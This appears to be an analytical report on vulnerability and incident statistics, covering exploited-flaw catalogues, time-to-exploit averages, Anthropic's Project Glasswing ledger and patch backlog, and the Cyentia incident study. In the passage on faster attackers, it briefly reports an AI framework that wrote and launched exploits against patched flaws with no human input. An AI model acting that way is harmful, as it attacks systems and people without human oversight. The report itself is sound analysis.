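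CISA's list had 1,814 entries by early December 2026, up from 1,484 at the end of 2025, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. CISA had therefore added 330 entries in 2026, compared with 245 in all of 2025. KBY Technologies found that the additions up to 27 November covered products from 123 vendors, up from 92 in the same period a year earlier. Cisco went from seven entries to 22.

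However, CISA marked 28 of the 2026 additions as flaws that ransomware gangs are known to have used, about the same as the 29 a year earlier. This is mildly reassuring about one costly type of crime, but CISA may learn of ransomware use only later, and a gang can hit any number of victims through a single flaw.

### A falling share and a rising number

Garrity also divides the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list by the number of CVEs published in the same period. This ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It must have been a little over 1.8% in the second half of 2025, since CVEs grew by 45% and exploited flaws by 10% from that half-year to the next. A reader could easily mistake the falling ratio for a fall in danger, even though the number of exploited flaws rose.

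| | 2025 | 2026, to 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs published | 48,150 | 100,222 |
| Exploited flaws as a share of CVEs | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list | 884 | about 1,400 (implied) |

The other two figures imply the 1,400, which VulnCheck has not reported. If it were right, exploited flaws would have risen by almost 60% while their share of CVEs fell by about a quarter. With twice as many CVEs, the share would have had to fall below 0.9% for the number of exploited flaws to stay the same.

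The implied number, 1,400, is probably too high, because it comes from applying the first half's share to November's much larger total. The Zero Day Clock's merged list, which includes VulnCheck's, had 674 additions by the end of August. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, additions would have had to rise from an average of 84 a month to about 300. But even at 84 a month, the year's total would pass 1,000, compared with 852 on the same list in 2025. So on any plausible figure, the number of exploited flaws is rising while the share of flaws that are exploited falls.

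The share also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a given flaw. Of Garrity's 495 exploited flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year. They count in the numerator but not in the denominator, which contains only new CVEs. The denominator can also grow for reasons unrelated to attackers. For example, when GitHub assigns CVE numbers to flaws that were already public, the share falls without anybody becoming safer.

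The Zero Day Clock shows CVEs and exploited flaws side by side under the rule "Two counts, never one ratio". It plots each as a running total through the year, so an unfinished year is compared only with the same months of earlier years. According to the site, CVEs grew partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue them, while the lists of exploited flaws "did not grow for that reason".

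That last claim is too strong. A flaw needs a CVE to get onto CISA's list, and Garrity links the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to WordPress specialists, including Patchstack, that had begun issuing CVEs in large numbers. The Zero Day Clock's figures fit this explanation. Exploited flaws in web publishing software and its add-ons rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 in 2026, which is more than two-fifths of the growth in the whole list. Those in operating systems rose only from 6.9 to 7.3. Some of the newly listed WordPress flaws may be of a kind that attackers already used in 2021, when fewer received CVEs.

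### Following flaws from the day they become public

Cohort analysis is a better way to test whether new flaws are more dangerous than old ones. It groups flaws by publication date and follows each group for the same length of time, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction come from the same group of flaws.

The Zero Day Clock counts the flaws that attackers used within 90 days of publication. Attackers used 270 of every 10,000 flaws rated critical and 92 of every 10,000 rated high. Severity scores therefore give some indication of the likelihood of attack as well as its consequences. Even so, 61% of the flaws that attackers used were rated below critical, because there are far more of those.

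In Garrity's cohort analysis, roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were known to be exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. (The earlier figures must also cover half-years, since VulnCheck's total for 2025 was 336.) Early exploitation thus stayed level while CVE numbers rose steeply. This is the best evidence that the extra flaws disclosed in early 2026 were mostly ones that attackers did not want, or could not use before defenders had dealt with them. The analysis does not cover flaws published since July, which make up two-thirds of the year's total.

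Recent cohorts of flaws always look safer than they will turn out to be, because many flaws are listed as exploited long after they are published. GCVE's *kev catalogs*, a comparison of several lists, shows that of the flaws CISA had listed by late September 2026, a quarter were added within eight days of publication, half within 246 days and three-quarters within 1,364 days, or nearly four years. If newer flaws follow that pattern, only about half of their eventual listings will have appeared after eight months. Comparing the flaws of 2026 with those of 2022 by listings to date therefore mostly compares their ages.

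The real delays may be somewhat shorter than GCVE's figures suggest, because CISA added many older flaws to its catalogue when it launched the catalogue in 2021. Analysts can compare flaws of different ages by tracking each one for the same period after publication, but they have to wait for that period to end. In early September, a 90-day window could include only flaws published by about 9 June, before most of the year's increase.

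### The flaws that AI found

If AI mainly finds flaws that attackers want, giving researchers better tools could be dangerous, since attackers can learn where to look from disclosures. To test whether it does, Garrity combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from a vulnerability research group at Berkeley. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 listed flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

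With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The comparison is also uneven, because the 1.4% includes old flaws that attackers started using in 2026, whereas most of the AI-found ones had probably been public for well under a year. More than 14 are therefore likely to end up on the list. The average flaw is also a poor standard of comparison. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-discovered flaws allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker elsewhere run programs on the victim's machine. Attackers especially value such flaws, so an average rate of exploitation might mean that defenders fixed them unusually quickly, or that attackers had not got to them yet.

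The largest gap in these figures is the flaws that attackers find with AI. The 1,061 flaws were all reported and credited to AI. If a criminal finds a flaw with AI and uses it, the flaw may appear on a KEV list, but the list will not show how the criminal found it. The 1.3% therefore covers only what happens after researchers disclose AI-found flaws, and does not measure how much AI helps attackers find their own.

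The BeyondTrust flaw illustrates the risk of disclosure. An autonomous AI agent built by the firm Hacktron AI found it, and six groups were using it within a week of its publication. We can't tell from this whether the discovery did harm overall, because an attacker might have found the same flaw later and kept it secret.

### How the average time to exploit became negative

Google's researchers put the average time to exploit at 63 days in 2018 and five days in 2023. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, gives a mean of minus seven days. The mean can be negative because the time is counted from the patch's release, and attackers exploit zero-days before a patch exists.

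The mean time from patch to first attack can be negative even when attackers start to use most flaws only after a patch exists. Suppose they start to use seven of ten flaws 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 days after the patch, and the other three 20, 30 and 60 days before it. The times add up to −70 days, so the mean is −7 days, but the median is 2.5 days after the patch.

A few long-running secret attacks can therefore move the mean a lot. If investigators discover that the attack thought to have begun 60 days before the patch actually began 200 days before it, the mean drops to −21, although no attacker has become faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day numbers may change as people discover past incidents, so better detection could make the average look worse. The trend also depends on whether the earlier averages included zero-days. An average that leaves them out can't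 fall below zero, so starting to include them would lower the average even if attackers were no faster.

VulnCheck's figures look completely different. Its median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer edition of Garrity's report, breaks the times down:

| Time from CVE to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
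|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years | 26% | 19% |

If every flaw in the top row counts as zero days, the mean for 2026 is at least 270 days, because a few very old flaws pull it up. A mean of 270, a median of 80 and Mandiant's −7 could all be correct. They differ in the starting date, the type of average and whether old flaws are included, so joining them into one trend would be misleading.

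The table also makes the fall in VulnCheck's median less alarming. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used within 31 days barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were very old.

This can happen without any change in how attackers behave. Suppose they always start exploiting 1% of flaws in the year of publication and another 1% the year after. If vendors publish 40,000 flaws a year, attackers start exploiting 400 flaws from the current year and 400 from the year before. If publication then doubles to 80,000, that year's figures become 800 and 400, so the typical exploited flaw is younger. The number of CVEs did double in 2026, so some fall in the median was to be expected.

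### Faster attackers or faster patching

Even a real fall in time to exploit has two possible explanations. Attackers may have become faster. Or defenders may be patching so quickly that slow attacks no longer pay, which leaves only the fast ones in the data. Both can produce exactly the same average, as an invented example shows:

| | Before | Attackers speed up | Defenders patch within a month |
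|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers first use after 5 days | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Flaws that attackers first use after 60 days | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean time to exploit | 32.5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Exploited flaws | 10 | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, almost no systems are vulnerable by day 60, when an attack is ready, so attackers give up on those five flaws. Time to exploit falls by 85% both here, where half the attacks have disappeared, and in the other case, where defenders have lost nearly two months in which to protect themselves against half the flaws.

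Direct evidence shows that some attackers have become faster. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI framework, discovered by Google and Mandiant, that exploited patched flaws without human input. Google's count of exploited flaws that already had a fix also nearly tripled, which suggests the same thing. If faster patching were the main cause of that increase, we would expect fewer exploited flaws overall, but every list has more. But the comparison isn't decisive, because attackers also had twice as many published flaws to choose from.

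Attackers still exploit old flaws despite patching. Rosendahl found that a third of the flaws CISA added to its list in the first nine months of 2026 had CVEs from 2025 or earlier, and took this as a sign that many organisations still patch late. Faster patching could explain the decline in very old flaws on VulnCheck's list, but the large number of new CVEs would also reduce the old flaws' share.

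The balance may also change over time. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects a "critical window of risk" while AI is becoming part of software development, after which it will make code harder to exploit than ever. DeSouza heads Google's security products business, which benefits if customers feel some urgency, but the argument matches the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which offense gains first and defense later.

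To tell faster attackers from faster patching, an analyst would need to know how many systems still lacked the fix on the day of the first attack. If that number is falling, harm could fall even as the time to exploit gets shorter. Neither KEV list records it, so the evidence has to come from data on repairs.

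## Flaws found and flaws fixed: Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic publishes repair data for many of the flaws its models find. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had similarly capable models. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). A public dashboard gives totals for the open-source findings, and a ledger lists thousands of them individually.

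Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. This is a large omission. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

### From a model's report to a fix

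A finding starts as a candidate, which is any crash or suspected flaw that a model reports. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, judge their severity and write up the real ones for the maintainers, who look after a project's code. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers have asked for every candidate. If the maintainer releases a patch, users still have to install it.

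| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (high or critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | not given | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | not recorded | not recorded |

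The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The May figures come from its first update on the project and from dashboard text quoted in the mailing-list discussion with greg k-h. VulnCheck's separate tally of CVEs credited to Anthropic rose from 126 in July to 442 on 9 November.

Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November, which Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes to a shortage of people to check them. Patching was slower still. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day to maintainers, and about three a day were patched. The share of reported findings with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported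 nothing more.

Not all of the 4,458 are real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without the independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. This is a small sample from one project, but if it were typical, much of the backlog would not be vulnerabilities. Maintainers would still have to read every report to find the real ones.

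### 217 fixes or 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes. Garrity, who wrote it, used the status marks in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out how the ledger's 7,349 entries divide:

| Status on 2 November | Entries |
|---|---|
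| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, or 4% of the findings reported to maintainers. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12% of reported findings. Dividing fixes by candidates is the least useful of these calculations, because maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was already making that comparison in June, mocking "23,019 whispers, 75 patches". The 75 patches were only for high or critical flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 530.

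Anthropic doesn't explain why 412 patched findings lack the "fixed" mark. It names a project in the ledger only when the agreed period of secrecy ends. VulnCheck could count the projects behind all 202 entries marked fixed in September, so the mark may apply only to findings that Anthropic has already made public. If so, the increase of just 15 since then partly reflects how fast Anthropic publishes findings, though Garrity treats it as a sign that repair has stalled.

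Garrity also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the bugs first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Anthropic had reported many of these to maintainers before it noticed, and its total of reports fell in November when it stopped counting them. The duplicates reflect poor sorting, which wastes maintainers' time, and are not evidence that outsiders found the same bugs.

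The criticism of Anthropic's "true positive rate" is stronger. The rate is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirm as real, including bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainer won't fix. It rose from 91.4% on 26 August to 94.2% in November. Between those dates, the number reviewed rose by 1,368 and the number confirmed rose by 1,433, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The number confirmed can rise by more than the number reviewed only if someone revised earlier verdicts or removed findings from the reviewed total, so the higher rate doesn't simply reflect better findings.

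Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed for a fix, some maintainers patched without announcing it, and the project was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The first reason explained much less by November, when any report sent before early August was more than 90 days old. Anthropic also wrote that a high or critical bug takes two weeks on average to patch. With 75 of 530 patched at the time, that average presumably covers only the bugs that maintainers fixed quickly, and it will rise as they patch the slower ones.

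Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared, and it doesn't seem to have replied to VulnCheck directly. But a week after VulnCheck's post, it changed its disclosure rules. From January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a high or critical flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and 45 days for any other. Anthropic's stated reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw no longer stays private for months. Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible and negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update.

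### Why a fix is not yet protection

A patch protects users only once they install it, and several other people may have to act first. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The wolfSSL team has patched it, but the maker of a home router, for example, still has to build the new library into its own software and release an update, which the owner then has to install. If the maker no longer supports that model, the router keeps the flaw for as long as it is in use.

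In the meantime, attackers can study the patch, which is easy with open-source software because developers make their changes in public. If a patch adds a check that a message header is no longer than 32 bytes, an attacker learns that older versions mishandle longer headers and can start building an attack on machines that still run them. Releasing a patch without an advisory still reveals the flaw, and users get no warning to update quickly. Anthropic therefore waits before it publishes full technical details, though attackers can still study the patch during the wait. The new rules will shorten the wait from 45 days to 30.

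### How quickly organisations install fixes

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* measures patch installation. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that in the 2026 edition the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's KEV list, down from 38%. If the 43 days held for the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, a typical organisation would still be patching when the full details came out after 30 days.

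The patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models, so Mythos can't have caused the slowdown. The security firm Qualys, which sells tools for managing flaws, supplied more than a billion repair records for the report. Organisations that pay for such tools probably patch faster than those that don't, and administrators have most reason to fix flaws on the KEV list first, so typical patching is likely to be slower than Verizon's median.

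*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, gives a median of only nine days from detection to closure, unchanged from earlier years. The two medians probably measure different things. If a company patches nine of ten affected machines on day nine and the last on day 43, the median time per machine is nine days, but the full repair takes 43, and an attacker may need only that last machine.

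### Exposure

Neither the number of fixes nor the speed of repair is enough alone to tell whether defenders are gaining. A better measure combines them:

exposure = unpatched systems × days open

The total is the sum over all flaws. In this invented example, each flaw affects 1,000 systems and every flaw gets fixed in the end:

| | Before | Discovery doubles, repair slows | Discovery doubles, repair speeds up |
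|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found and fixed | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Average days until a system has the fix | 30 | 45 | 12 |
| Exposure, in system-days | 3.0 million | 9.0 million | 2.4 million |

In the middle column, defenders fix twice as many flaws, but exposure triples. If discovery doubles, they would have to halve the repair time to keep exposure constant.

Something similar happened among Qualys's customers between 2024 and 2025. An instance here is one KEV-listed flaw on one machine, and the last two rows follow from the first two:

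| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 296 million | 527 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Closed within 28 days | 216 million | 343 million |
| Open after 28 days | 80 million | 184 million |

Organisations closed almost 60% more instances within four weeks, but the number still open after that more than doubled. Over Qualys's full four-year series, the share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% at the start to 35% in 2025, while the number still open grew from 31 million to 184 million. Some of that growth may have come from Qualys scanning more machines, so the average machine's exposure could have risen much less.

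Another problem is that if "days open" starts at disclosure rather than when the flaw entered the code, every discovery adds to measured exposure, even one that makes people safer.

Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 systems. While the flaw is secret, each system has a 0.01% chance per day of being attacked through it by someone who found it independently. After disclosure, the chance rises to 0.1%. If nobody discloses the flaw for 1,000 days, we expect 100 attacks. If a researcher discloses it now and the average system gets the fix after 45 days, we expect 45. Disclosure raises measured exposure from zero to 45,000 system-days but cuts expected attacks by more than half. It increases expected attacks only if the average system takes longer than 100 days to get the fix.

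AI can change both of these chances. If attackers' models find secret flaws more often, leaving those flaws undisclosed becomes more dangerous, which is Anthropic's argument for shorter deadlines. If AI also helps attackers turn patches into working attacks, delays in installing patches become more dangerous too. Attackers use few disclosed flaws, and VulnCheck knows of attacks through only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. An exposure figure is therefore more informative when it gives extra weight to the kinds of flaw that attackers use.

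### What a ledger would have to record

Any successor to the current ledger should keep its use of hashes. Anthropic enters a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from its details, before it publishes the details. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check that the text is unchanged. Anthropic never removes hashes, so a withdrawn finding remains visible. But more than 30,000 candidates have no entry, so outsiders can't check them.

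To measure defence, a ledger would need to date each stage of every finding, including the release that contains the fix. Analysts could then calculate what share of each month's reports had a fix after 30, 60 and 90 days. Those shares would keep unfixed flaws in the denominator, which would avoid the bias in Anthropic's two-week average. Anthropic would have to keep its definitions the same between updates or recalculate the old totals when it changed them. As with the kernel's bug reports, each entry should also note any earlier report of the same bug and the tool that found it. Partners could add monthly totals for their own products without naming the flaws.

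The hardest item to collect is the number of systems that still lack the fix. Companies often know which versions their customers run if their programs update automatically, and internet scans can read version numbers from many servers. But there may be no good count for a library like wolfSSL, which is built into other companies' devices. In that case, the ledger should mark the number as unknown.

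## Public records of security incidents: the Cyentia study of 2008 to 2024

Records of actual incidents measure harm more directly than counts of flaws or fixes do, because an unpatched system causes no harm until somebody breaks into it. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (IRIS, 2025), produced by the cyber risk research firm Cyentia Institute and sponsored by CISA, analyses such records from 2008 to 2024. Its main figures show incidents becoming far more common and far more expensive, though some of the rise comes from changes in what companies report. Nearly all of the period came before AI could run attacks by itself, so the study is mostly useful as a baseline for later years.

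### From public records to a yearly probability

IRIS uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents compiled by Zywave, a firm that serves the insurance market. Zywave finds them in breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and replies to freedom of information requests. Cyentia's analysts, helped by language-processing software, assign each incident to one of nine types, such as ransomware, accidental disclosure or system intrusion. The database has no record of attacks that companies did not disclose or never noticed.

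The analysts divide the records into overlapping 12-month windows and count each organisation's incidents in each window. They fit a probability distribution to these counts, let it change over time, and use it to estimate the chance that an organisation has at least one incident in a year.

This calculation counts only organisations that appear in the database, because nobody knows how many exist worldwide. Suppose a country has a million firms, 100,000 of them have ever had a recorded incident, and 9,300 have one this year. The chance of an incident this year is 9.3% among firms in the database but 0.93% among all firms. The Cyentia Institute calls its figure an upper bound and prefers it because a cautious estimate suits risk managers. The probability comes from the same records as the incident count, so a rise in one does not independently confirm a rise in the other.

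| | 2008 | 2024 | 2024 as a multiple of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents per quarter | about 450 | about 3,000 | 6.7 |
| Yearly chance of at least one incident | 2.5% | 9.3% | 3.7 |
| Median loss per incident | $190,000 | $2.9m | 15 |
| 90th percentile loss | $6.0m | $28.5m | 4.8 |
| Median loss as a share of the firm's revenue | 0.08% | 0.65% | 8 |

The losses are in 2024 dollars, so inflation does not explain the increase. They mainly cover direct costs, such as lost revenue and the cost of responding to the attack. Most incidents in the database have no loss figure.

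Some of the published numbers conflict, though not enough to change the direction of any trend. IRIS reports a 650% rise in incidents, but an increase from 450 to 3,000 is 567%. The web summary, Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), calls the rise "sixfold", which is closer. For companies with revenue above $100 billion, the yearly chance of an incident fell by 50% according to the key findings, but by a third according to the text beside the chart.

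A more serious conflict is that the median loss for 2024 is $2.9 million in the trend chart but $950,000 in a later comparison of data sources. The typical loss rose fivefold from 2008 to 2024 if the lower figure is right, and fifteenfold if the higher one is. The higher figure may be the end of a fitted trend line, and the lower one a simple median of that year's losses. The lower figure fits better with the losses for separate types of incident.

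### How the mix of incidents changes the averages

| | Median loss, 2008 | Median loss, 2024 | 90th percentile, 2008 | 90th percentile, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $156,000 | $3.2m | $5.0m | $27.6m |
| System intrusion | $645,000 | $1.3m | $221m | $7.4m |
| Accidental disclosure and insider misuse | $150,000 | $6,900 | $2.3m | $1.6m |

System intrusion is the most common type of incident in the database, so an overall median loss of $2.9 million would be surprising unless nearly all the incidents with loss figures were ransomware or a type the table leaves out.

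Disclosure laws probably explain much of the fall in the bottom row. As more laws required companies to report even minor leaks, the record gained many incidents that cost very little, which raised the incident count and lowered the typical loss. The Cyentia Institute found a growing cluster of small losses in the overall distribution and traced it mainly to accidental disclosures.

A change in the mix of incidents can also raise the median loss. Suppose a country has 60 leaks costing $10,000 each and 40 ransomware attacks costing $3 million each. The median loss is $10,000. If the next year brings 40 leaks and 60 attacks, with the same cost per incident, the median rises to $3 million. That is 300 times higher, although neither type of incident costs more and the total loss has risen by only about half. Something like this has happened in the real data, where ransomware's share of incidents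 grew steeply from about 2019 while that of accidental disclosure dropped.

While ransomware losses rose, the 90th percentile of losses from intrusions fell by 97%, which Cyentia's analysts call "both dramatic and curious". Better defence may be part of the reason. Among retailers, the median loss fell from $6.5 million to about $142,000, and the analysts suspect that chip cards and stricter payment-card standards left thieves less to steal. But the 2008 figure may be unusually high, since the years around it included some of the largest card thefts on record. The 2024 figure may also be too low, because lawsuits over a large intrusion can take years to settle.

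### The false dip of late 2024

In the original data, the number of incidents drops sharply in the last quarter of 2024. To check whether the drop was real, the Cyentia Institute used data from Feedly, a service whose AI model collects media reports of cyberattacks. Feedly found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter, enough to fill the gap. Cyentia concluded that the drop came from delays in reporting.

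They are very likely right, but the two sources cover different kinds of incidents. The median loss among Feedly's incidents was $28.5 million, about 30 times the $950,000 in the main database for the same year, because journalists write about large attacks, while insurers also want to know about small ones. So 3,500 is evidence against a real fall but not a good estimate of what the database will eventually show.

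Researchers can also correct for lag by measuring how much the counts for earlier quarters grew after they were first taken. If the database usually holds 60% of a quarter's eventual incidents after six months, a six-month count of 1,800 suggests a final total of 3,000. This works only while reporting delays stay the same. If a new law made companies report faster, the six-month count might already include 80% of the total, and dividing by 0.6 would show a rise in incidents that hadn't happened.

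### Why probability times the median is not expected loss

Multiplying the yearly probability of an incident by the typical loss does not give the expected yearly loss. The result would be about $270,000 for 2024 (9.3% of $2.9 million) and under $5,000 for 2008 (2.5% of $190,000), which would wrongly suggest a 57-fold rise.

Expected loss depends on the mean, which reflects rare, very expensive incidents that barely affect the median. Across 2015 to 2024, the median loss in IRIS was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, about 23 times higher. A firm with a 9.3% chance of one incident a year would expect to lose about $1.3 million using the mean, compared with $56,000 using the median. The $1.3 million is still a rough estimate, because it assumes that incidents without a published loss cost as much as those with one, and because the 9.3% is an upper bound.

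The median and the mean can also move in opposite directions, as in this invented example of ten incidents a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary incidents, each | $200,000 | $3m |
| One very large incident | $200m | $30m |
| Median loss | $200,000 | $3m |
| Total loss | $201.8m | $57m |

The typical victim loses 15 times as much, yet total harm has fallen by 72%. IRIS shows a similar pattern for system intrusions, where the median loss doubled but the largest losses fell sharply. For incidents of all types, the 90th percentile rose along with the median, so there is no sign that total losses fell. The published figures don't include a mean for each year, so they can't show how fast the total rose.

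### Small firms, large firms and the claim about trailing-edge organisations

Companies with revenue below $100 million account for the largest share of incidents in IRIS, and their share is growing, but there are also far more of them. When the Cyentia Institute adjusts for the number of firms of each size, the ranking reverses, and the largest companies are hit most often by a wide margin.

The study describes companies with revenue above $100 billion as having 620 times more incidents than there are companies. This multiple makes sense as the group's share of incidents divided by its share of firms, so that 1 is the average. It can't literally be the number of incidents per company in a single year, because 19 such companies would then account for all of the roughly 12,000 incidents recorded, and dozens of companies are that large. The last column below combines each group's multiple with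 the 6.7-fold rise in all incidents, assuming the number of firms stayed the same.

| Annual revenue | Multiple of the average, 2009 | Multiple of the average, 2024 | Implied change in incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10m | 0.24 | 0.53 | 15 times |
| $10m to $100m | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9 times |
| $100m to $1bn | 17 | 7.2 | 2.8 times |
| $1bn to $10bn | 110 | 32 | 1.9 times |
| $10bn to $100bn | 530 | 77 | no change |
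| Over $100bn | 3,600 | 620 | 1.1 times |

On these figures, the largest companies had about as many recorded incidents each in 2024 as 15 years earlier, and nearly all the growth was among smaller firms. The modelled probabilities show a similar but weaker pattern. The chance of an incident more than doubled for firms below $100 million and fell for the very largest.

A typical incident also costs a small firm a larger share of its revenue. From 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $357,000 for firms with revenue below $100 million and $2.2 million for those above $10 billion. The first loss is 0.7% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 million, and the second is 0.01% for one that takes in $20 billion.

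Murphy and Stone expect AI to make matters worse for poorly defended, trailing-edge organisations. They start from a simple economic model in which a criminal attacks only if the expected takings exceed the cost. For example, an attack on a small firm with a 5% chance of yielding a $50,000 ransom brings in $2,500 on average. A criminal would not spend $5,000 on skilled labour for that attack, but if AI cut the labour cost to $1,000, every similar firm would become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets less skilled people launch attacks and removes some of the clues that police use to identify attackers.

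The IRIS figures fit the first part of this argument, since criminals seem to have moved to smaller targets. Attacks on public-facing web applications, which can exploit published flaws, rose about sixfold among smaller firms. But most of this rise happened before AI could carry out such attacks, so AI can't have been the main cause. Cyentia's analysts suggest that criminals turned to high-volume attacks on easy targets, and that small firms put more of their business online than they could defend. Disclosure laws may also have brought more small firms into the record. If the rise among small firms outpaced the rise among large ones by a wider margin after 2024 than before, that would be evidence that AI played a part.

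Revenue is also only a rough guide to how well a firm defends itself. Equifax, one of Murphy and Stone's main examples, was a large credit-reporting company with a security executive and regular audits. An audit had found eight weaknesses in how it managed patches, but Equifax didn't act on the recommendations. In 2017 it missed one old web application when it installed a critical patch, and intruders took records on about 148 million Americans. A better test of the claim would group firms by how quickly they install patches and compare how often each group has an incident. The repair data from security vendors might make this possible.

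### An earlier study that found no trend

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) examined American data breaches from 2005 to September 2015 in *Hype and heavy tails* and found that neither their size nor their frequency had increased. Their data came from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that lists publicly reported breaches. They used the 2,253 of 4,571 breaches for which the list gave the number of exposed records.

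They treated malicious breaches, such as hacking, separately from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. For each group they modelled the number of breaches per day, with an average rate μ that could change over time t:

log μ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + … + b_d·t^d

With d = 0 the rate is constant, with d = 1 it rises or falls steadily, and higher values allow more complicated curves. A more complicated curve always fits past data at least as well, so Edwards and colleagues chose the version with the lowest score on the Bayesian information criterion:

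BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

L measures how well the model fits, n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters. Each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. For both groups, the best-scoring models had a constant rate and a constant typical size. The median size was 383 records for negligent breaches and 3,141 for malicious ones. Breaches of at least 500,000 records also showed no trend.

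Because of the penalty, the method can miss a slow rise. A rough calculation suggests that, with 781 malicious breaches over almost 11 years, it would miss steady growth of up to about 3% a year, or more than a third over the whole period. It would have detected growth similar to that in IRIS.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. In IRIS, incidents increased until about 2013, levelled off, and rose again from around 2019 as ransomware spread. The earlier study's data end four years before that second rise. Edwards and colleagues also counted only breaches with a known number of exposed records, whereas IRIS includes attacks that shut systems down without exposing data. They left out more than half of the breaches on the list, and if the excluded breaches grew faster, the rest would look flat. The results therefore disagree mainly about 2008 to 2013, when incidents in IRIS rose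 steadily, which its analysts attribute to large breaches and new disclosure laws.

Edwards and colleagues also showed that a change over a single year can easily mislead. They simulated thousands of possible histories using their model, in which nothing changes over time. The number of exposed records still rose by 282% or more in 17.6% of the year-to-year comparisons, because breach sizes are heavy-tailed. The researchers suggest that defenders may have improved about as fast as attackers, which would keep breaches level, but their data can't distinguish that explanation from one in which neither side improved.

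### New reporting rules

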